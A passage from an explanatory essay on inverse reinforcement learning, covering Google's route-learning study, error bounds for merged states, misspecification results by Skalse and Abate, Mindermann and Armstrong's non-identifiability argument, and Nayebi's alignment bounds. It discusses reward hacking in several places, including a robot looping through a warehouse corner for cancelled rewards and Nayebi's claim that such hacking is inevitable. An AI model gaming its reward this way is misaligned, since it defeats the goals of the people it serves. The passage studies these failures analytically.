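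The headline improvement of 16 to 24% is a relative increase in exact matches over Google's baseline. For cars worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The 24% is for two-wheelers in the test areas only, because Google didn't have two-wheeler data for the whole world. A route that differs in even one segment out of a hundred doesn't count as an exact match. On a measure of how much the two routes overlap, the worldwide score for cars rose less, from 0.69 to 0.72.

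Training the worldwide model on a large cluster took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor. This is strong evidence that IRL is tractable on a network of this size when the map and the destinations are known. The result is consistent with the hardness theorems, because road routing lacks the features their proofs rely on, such as encrypted messages or many hidden goals.

### What the learned reward contains

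The evidence that the system recovered drivers' preferences is much weaker. The map data marked one road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers used the road anyway, so the learner gave that segment a large positive adjustment. This improves the directions, but the adjustment corrects an error in the map and doesn't measure what drivers value. If Google fixed the map and kept the adjustment, the system would overrate the road.

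Everyone in the data also had navigation switched on, so some drivers presumably took a road because they were following the app's directions. A learner that treats every turn as a free choice would mistake this for a preference for the road.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, make the general point that a model can match observed routes without recovering drivers' preferences. A driver who avoids a toll road may dislike the price, have to drop a child at school, or not know about the road. The apparent detour may also come from a gap in the GPS record. A flexible enough reward function can fit the observed route equally well whichever explanation is true.

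A reward that captured stable preferences should also work in new places. When Barnes and colleagues tested each region's model in other regions, accuracy fell. They attribute this to local preferences, but differences in road conditions or map errors could also lower accuracy. The adjustments for individual turns can't transfer, since each applies to only one place on the map.

Barnes reports that the model also improved routes in live experiments with Google Maps users, but gives no figures. Privacy rules prevent Google from releasing the trips, so outside researchers can't repeat the study on the same data, and no independent replication at this scale seems to have been published. Tran and colleagues, who reviewed research up to August 2026, find good evidence that IRL can plan over large networks, but much less evidence that the rewards it learns predict how travellers respond to real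 interventions, such as a new toll or a closed road.

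## When a simplifying assumption is justified

Barnes and colleagues could safely split road segments in Google Maps because splitting left the total reward of every route unchanged. They had no such proof for dividing the world into regions, so the evidence for that step is how well the resulting routes matched drivers' choices. An engineer can justify an assumption by proving that it changes nothing, by proving a limit on the error it causes, or by testing it. But a proof that an assumption is safe for planning may not apply to inferring a reward.

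### Merging states without loss

Suppose the warehouse model with 2,000 states, half of them with a loaded forklift, also records the pallet's colour, which can be any of ten. The number of states rises to 11,000, and a planning sweep takes about 30 times as long. If the colour affects nothing else, the engineer can leave it out.

In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared several rules for merging states. Under the strictest rule, two states can merge if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each merged group. The best policy for the merged model is then also best for the original. A much looser rule merges states whenever the same action is best in both. Li, Walsh and Littman showed that under this rule, the best policy for the merged model may not be best for the original.

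The strict rule is hard to apply in IRL because the learner doesn't know the rewards. It can compare transitions using environment data, but it is still trying to find out whether red and blue pallets earn the same reward. The expert's behaviour provides a partial check. If two states are interchangeable, an expert who follows the noisy-choice rule chooses each action with the same probability in both, so a clear difference in behaviour is a reason to treat them as separate.

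Matching behaviour is weaker evidence that pallet colours can be merged. Suppose red pallets hold glass, but every aisle has a smooth floor, so drivers handle all colours alike. If the owner then opens a shortcut over a steep ramp, drivers will keep the glass off it, but a learner that had merged the colours would send the glass over the ramp.

### Errors with a known limit

Merged states usually differ a little. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for any action, the states in a group differ by at most ε in reward and by at most η in the probability of reaching any given set of groups. A standard argument shows that a planner who uses the merged model loses at most

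$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon+\frac{\gamma\,\eta}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and identical transitions, the loss is at most 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the transitions also differ by one percentage point, the bound rises to 2 points, because reaching the wrong state affects all later rewards.

This limit is useful for planning with a known reward, but in IRL, small errors in the model can still cause large errors in the inferred reward.

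### Which errors leave the reward usable

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study what happens when the learner is wrong about how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. They assume that the learner knows the expert's exact policy, so limited data cannot cause errors. They ask whether the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

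A learner that assumes the expert is perfectly optimal has no guarantee if that assumption is even slightly wrong. The noisy-choice rule is more robust. If the learner applies it to the value of taking each action and then acting optimally, the learned reward has the correct optimal policies as long as the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. This holds even if the expert's mistakes don't follow the exponential formula.

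The full ranking of policies is more sensitive to error, and a wrong value of β is the only mistake that leaves it unchanged. This mistake is harmless because doubling β affects behaviour in the same way as doubling every reward, which doesn't change which of two policies earns more. A wrong estimate of the expert's randomness is also harmless in maximum causal entropy IRL, where the expert allows for its own future randomness. Skalse and Abate rank this model between the other two in overall robustness.

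None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct values would give nearly correct results, but left the question open. They later proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that there is no such guarantee.

To do this, they needed to measure how wrong a reward is. Their measure, STARC distance, removes the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking of policies, scales what remains to a length of one, and takes half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, the angle between the scaled rewards is 60 degrees. The numerical difference between the original rewards would be a poor measure, because rewards of 0.001 and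 −0.001 for a delivery are almost equal but recommend opposite behaviour.

Even a tiny error in the discount factor leaves the learner with no guarantee that the distance will be below 0.5. For example, suppose the true discount factor is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91. The learned reward might include a bonus of 910 points for entering one corner of the warehouse and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next move. At a discount factor of 0.91 these cancel, because the penalty comes one step later and 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. They don't change the behaviour the learner predicts, so it can't rule them out from the demonstrations. But a robot that plans with the correct factor discounts the penalty to 900 and gains 10 points from each visit. If a delivery is worth 1 point, the robot will drive in and out of the corner instead of delivering pallets.

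A small error in the transition probabilities can do the same. Suppose the learner's model gives a forklift a 50% chance of skidding when it turns on a wet patch. A reward of 1,000 for skidding and −1,000 for not skidding then averages zero. If the true chance is 51%, the same reward averages 20 points per turn.

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. With β = 1, a driver who values the left aisle 0.001 points more than the right one takes it on 50.025% of trips, and a driver with the opposite preference takes it on 49.975%. The STARC distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum, although their behaviour is almost identical. Mistaking one driver's preference for the other's is a fairly minor error, because neither cares much which aisle to take. A driver with a preference of half a point takes the preferred aisle 62% of the time, and a tiny change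 in the observed frequencies can't reverse that.

The examples with the corner and the wet patch depend on a learner that accepts enormous rewards that happen to cancel. They don't contradict Metelli and colleagues' result that a small transition error barely changes the feasible reward set. Some reward in the learner's set remains close to the true one, but the learner may pick another. A preference for small rewards would make the 910-point bonus unlikely, and a reward built from a few features, such as moves and crossings, couldn't express it at all. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates may restore some guarantees, provided that the true reward is still among them.

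Even a perfect model does not generally guarantee that the learned reward will still have the right optimal policies after the environment changes. According to Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, the guarantee holds if only the agent's starting state changes, but no standard model provides it if the transitions or the discount factor change.

### A commuter's weekends

Testing can expose errors that nobody has proved a limit on, but the choice of test matters. Consider a commuter who takes the fast road from Monday to Friday and the scenic road at weekends. An engineer builds a model that leaves out the day of the week. With β = 1, a noisy-choice learner infers a fixed preference for the fast road of

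$$\ln\frac{5/7}{2/7}=\ln\frac52\approx 0.92.$$

The model predicts that the commuter will take the fast road on 71% of days, which matches the actual share every week. But it predicts the same 71% chance on Saturdays and Sundays, when the commuter never takes that road.

If the engineer holds out a random tenth of the days and compares the average prediction with the average choice, the two still match. Comparing them separately for weekdays and weekends reveals the error. Two weeks of data are enough, because if the day of the week made no difference, the chance that four scenic trips in 14 days would fall on exactly the four weekend days is 1 in 1,001.

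If the engineer doesn't think to check the day, a more general test is whether yesterday's choice helps predict today's. The commuter takes the fast road 80% of the time after a day on the fast road, but only 50% of the time after a day on the scenic road. The model predicts 71% in both cases. The difference shows that the model is missing something, but doesn't identify what.

Changing the environment is a harder test. Suppose a new city toll on the fast road costs the commuter 1 point. The commuter's estimated preference for the fast road falls from 0.92 to −0.08, so the model predicts that use of the road will drop from 71% to 48% of days. If the commuter has to be at work on time and values that at far more than 1 point, they will use the fast road as often as before and the forecast will be wrong.

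The engineer can also test the model by altering it. For example, they can simulate a commuter with known preferences, say 2 points for the fast road on weekdays and 2 points for the scenic road at weekends. A learner that ignores the day infers a single preference of about 0.68 points for the fast road, which shows how badly the omission distorts the answer. The engineer can also repeat the inference on the real data with slightly different discount factors, transition probabilities or lists of features. If the recommended behaviour stays the same, it doesn't depend heavily on those choices. If it changes, the engineer has to find out which version is right. Discount factors and transition probabilities are the obvious ones to vary first, given the theorems about them.

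### Separating goals from mistakes

Even if the engineer adds the day to the model and the model passes every test, it still isn't clear whether the commuter takes the slow road at weekends for the scenery or by mistake, perhaps because of an old belief that the fast road closes on Saturdays. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't settle such questions.

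Mindermann and Armstrong call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases, a planner. The learner must split the observed policy into a planner and a reward. They assume the learner knows the environment and the person's whole policy. It therefore already has the right states, the right actions and all the data it could use, so no better assumption about states or actions can help.

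Any reward can fit, given a suitable planner. The following explanations of the commuter all predict the same choices:

- The commuter likes the scenery at weekends and plans well.
- The commuter dislikes the scenery at weekends and always picks the worst option.
- The commuter wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The commuter's only goal is to make exactly these choices.

If every reward remains possible, a robot that acts for the commuter can't rule out a serious mistake. Whatever it does, it loses at least half as much under some reward as the worst policy could. For a single choice between two actions with rewards from −1 to 1, the worst possible loss is 2 points. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller one.

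Scientists usually choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that some useless explanations are almost as short as the shortest one that fits. Such an explanation can be built by adding a few instructions to the shortest program that produces a fitting pair. These instructions run the planner on the reward, record the resulting policy, and output a new reward and planner. The new reward is 1 for each action that matches the policy, and the new planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The new program is only slightly longer, but its reward is for copying past behaviour, like the reward in the grid that sends an agent into a wall forever.

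Simplicity also can't reliably distinguish a reward from its opposite. If the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner picks the worst action instead of the best, the behaviour stays the same and the change adds little or nothing to the program's length.

Mindermann and Armstrong go further and argue that a sensible explanation is probably more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify in intricate detail how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and individuals sometimes change their minds about it. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but even if it is false, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite.

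One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that their claim is false in some languages, such as one that abbreviates the sensible explanation to a single symbol. But someone would need to know the sensible explanation already to design that language, so the language doesn't help a learner that is still looking for the explanation.

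Another objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that people must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and see finding a minimal set as the natural next step. The noisy-choice rule is one such assumption. It rules out the possibility that a commuter always picks the worst option, but it is too strong, because under it a consistent mistake about Saturday closures would be interpreted as a love of scenery. One early attempt at a compromise, which they describe as promising, starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit systematic errors.

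The result matters much less for some uses than for others. All four explanations of the commuter predict the same trips, so a traffic forecaster doesn't need to choose between them. But a company does need to choose if it wants its self-driving car to take the commuter where they would like to go.

### How much people and machines have to agree on

Even if people can supply the missing assumptions, telling a machine everything that matters might take too long. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N people and AI systems who must agree on M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D states. The participants may start with different beliefs, and they exchange messages until their expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

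Nayebi proves that some problems of this kind require at least on the order of

$$M N^2\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

bits of communication, however much computing power the participants have. He also gives a procedure that always succeeds within about MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, up to a constant factor. For two participants and one objective, this is D + 1/(ε²δ²). With ε = δ = 0.1 the second term is 10,000, so in a warehouse model with 2 million states almost the whole cost comes from D. If both participants start with the same beliefs, the D term disappears.

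He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. The lower bound supports this only if there are an enormous number of separate values. For ten participants, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, the expression comes to about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. If each of 2 trillion states needed its own objective, it would come to about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ bits. The theorem doesn't show which of these cases is closer to human values. Training on a large body of human writing might also make much of the information easy to supply, though the machine would still have to acquire it.

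Nayebi argues that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward, is "globally inevitable" for agents with limited computing power in large state spaces. The supporting theorem is about participants who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two participants' beliefs differ only about an event with a probability of one in a billion, they need about a billion samples to notice. Nayebi constructs a case in which the probability of the event shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially, reaching about 10⁴³ with 100 states.

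The theorem shows that sampling can miss rare states, but not that reward hacking is inevitable, because nobody in it optimizes a learned reward. For reward hacking to occur, the learner must also overrate a state it has missed, and the optimizer must be able to find and reach that state, as the delivery planner does when it finds the playground shortcut. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and its participants can evaluate an objective only one state at a time, whereas a rule such as "never drive where children play" covers many states that nobody has sampled.

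Nayebi also calculates an upper bound on the number of steps that two participants with limited computing power would need to agree about a single objective using one particular procedure. The bound is larger than the number of atoms in the universe, but the participants might need fewer steps.

His practical advice is more convincing than the claim of inevitability. He recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating tests on the states where errors would be most dangerous. Suppose one state out of 2 million has a disastrous error in its reward. Random testing needs about 6 million samples to find it with 95% probability. If the engineer knows the error is in one of 200 states near pedestrian crossings, about 600 samples are enough. This reduction depends on knowing which states are dangerous, and tests limited to those 200 would miss an error anywhere else.

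Nayebi's bounds have limited implications for IRL because his participants talk to each other and can evaluate the objectives directly, while an IRL learner only watches and never sees a score. The earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), translates cooperative IRL into this framework by treating each combination of world state, human action and robot action as one state. For a grid with 25 squares and four actions each, that gives 25 × 4 × 4 = 400 states. The messages then represent each player's expected reward. This covers a person and a robot trying to understand each other, but it doesn't give the number of demonstrations a passive observer needs.

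### Whether the general case is the right test

Mindermann and Armstrong assume a learner that has complete information about a person's behaviour, and Nayebi's lower bound holds even with unlimited computing power. The AI safety researchers Michael Cohen and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether such idealized cases are a good test of a real proposal.

In a short proposal for IRL in general environments, Cohen objected that standard algorithms assume a finite list of states and a record of human actions. He argued that an AI has to cope with environments of every kind to learn human goals. He therefore wanted researchers to analyse an ideal learner that considers a very large class of possible worlds, including the true one, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

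Cohen argued that any competent agent needs an accurate model of the world, and that the ideal learner's model also becomes accurate, so a competent real system will resemble the ideal one. If the ideal version of an idea is unsafe, the real version probably is too, unless there is a specific reason its small errors would prevent the failure. He added that such failures are easier to spot in the ideal version.

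Shah, who worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, replied that the systems people build will look nothing like this ideal. He also rejected the suggestion that researchers at the centre considered IRL nearly complete. More fundamentally, he objected that dividing an agent into goals, a model of the world and planning is the wrong way to understand it. Cohen then asked whether the argument would hold for proposals that make this division, as IRL does. Shah said it plausibly would, and that he saw nothing obviously wrong with it.

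They disagreed less about IRL than it first appeared. An ideal learner is a good test for ambiguity, because if it can't answer a question with complete knowledge of behaviour, no learner can answer it with less data. But this test misses computational problems like Kosoy's, which an ideal learner solves by breaking the encryption. The ideal case is also too demanding a standard for a system with a narrow job. Google Maps doesn't have to recognize human actions in arbitrary worlds, and failing to do so would be no reason to distrust its directions.

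Cohen also pointed out that even the ideal learner may remain uncertain about the reward forever. Shah asked why that matters if the learner is certain about the right policy. Whether it matters depends on what someone intends to do with the reward.

### What to check for each use

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) makes the same distinction. A learner that imitates an expert doesn't need the expert's true reward as long as the reward it learns helps it behave well, but a learner meant to understand someone's preferences does need that person's true reward. The table shows how this distinction applies to the assumptions in a model.

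| Use of the learned reward | What has to be right | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour in the same conditions | How often the expert makes each choice in each kind of situation | Hide whole days, drivers or places, and compare predictions with choices separately for each group |
| Predicting behaviour after a change | Also the transitions, the discount factor and the expert's response to whatever changes | Compare predictions with what people did after a similar change in the past |
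| Imitating the expert | The behaviour that results, including recovery from mistakes | Run the learned policy and compare its results with the expert's |
| Optimizing the reward | The ranking of policies the expert never used, and the division between goals and mistakes | Repeat the inference with other discount factors, transitions and models of error, and have people inspect the resulting plans, starting with the most dangerous states |

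A model of the commuter passes the first check if it includes the day, and a car that copies the commuter's trips may pass the third. Neither result shows that the commuter would want a car to take the scenic road on a public holiday.
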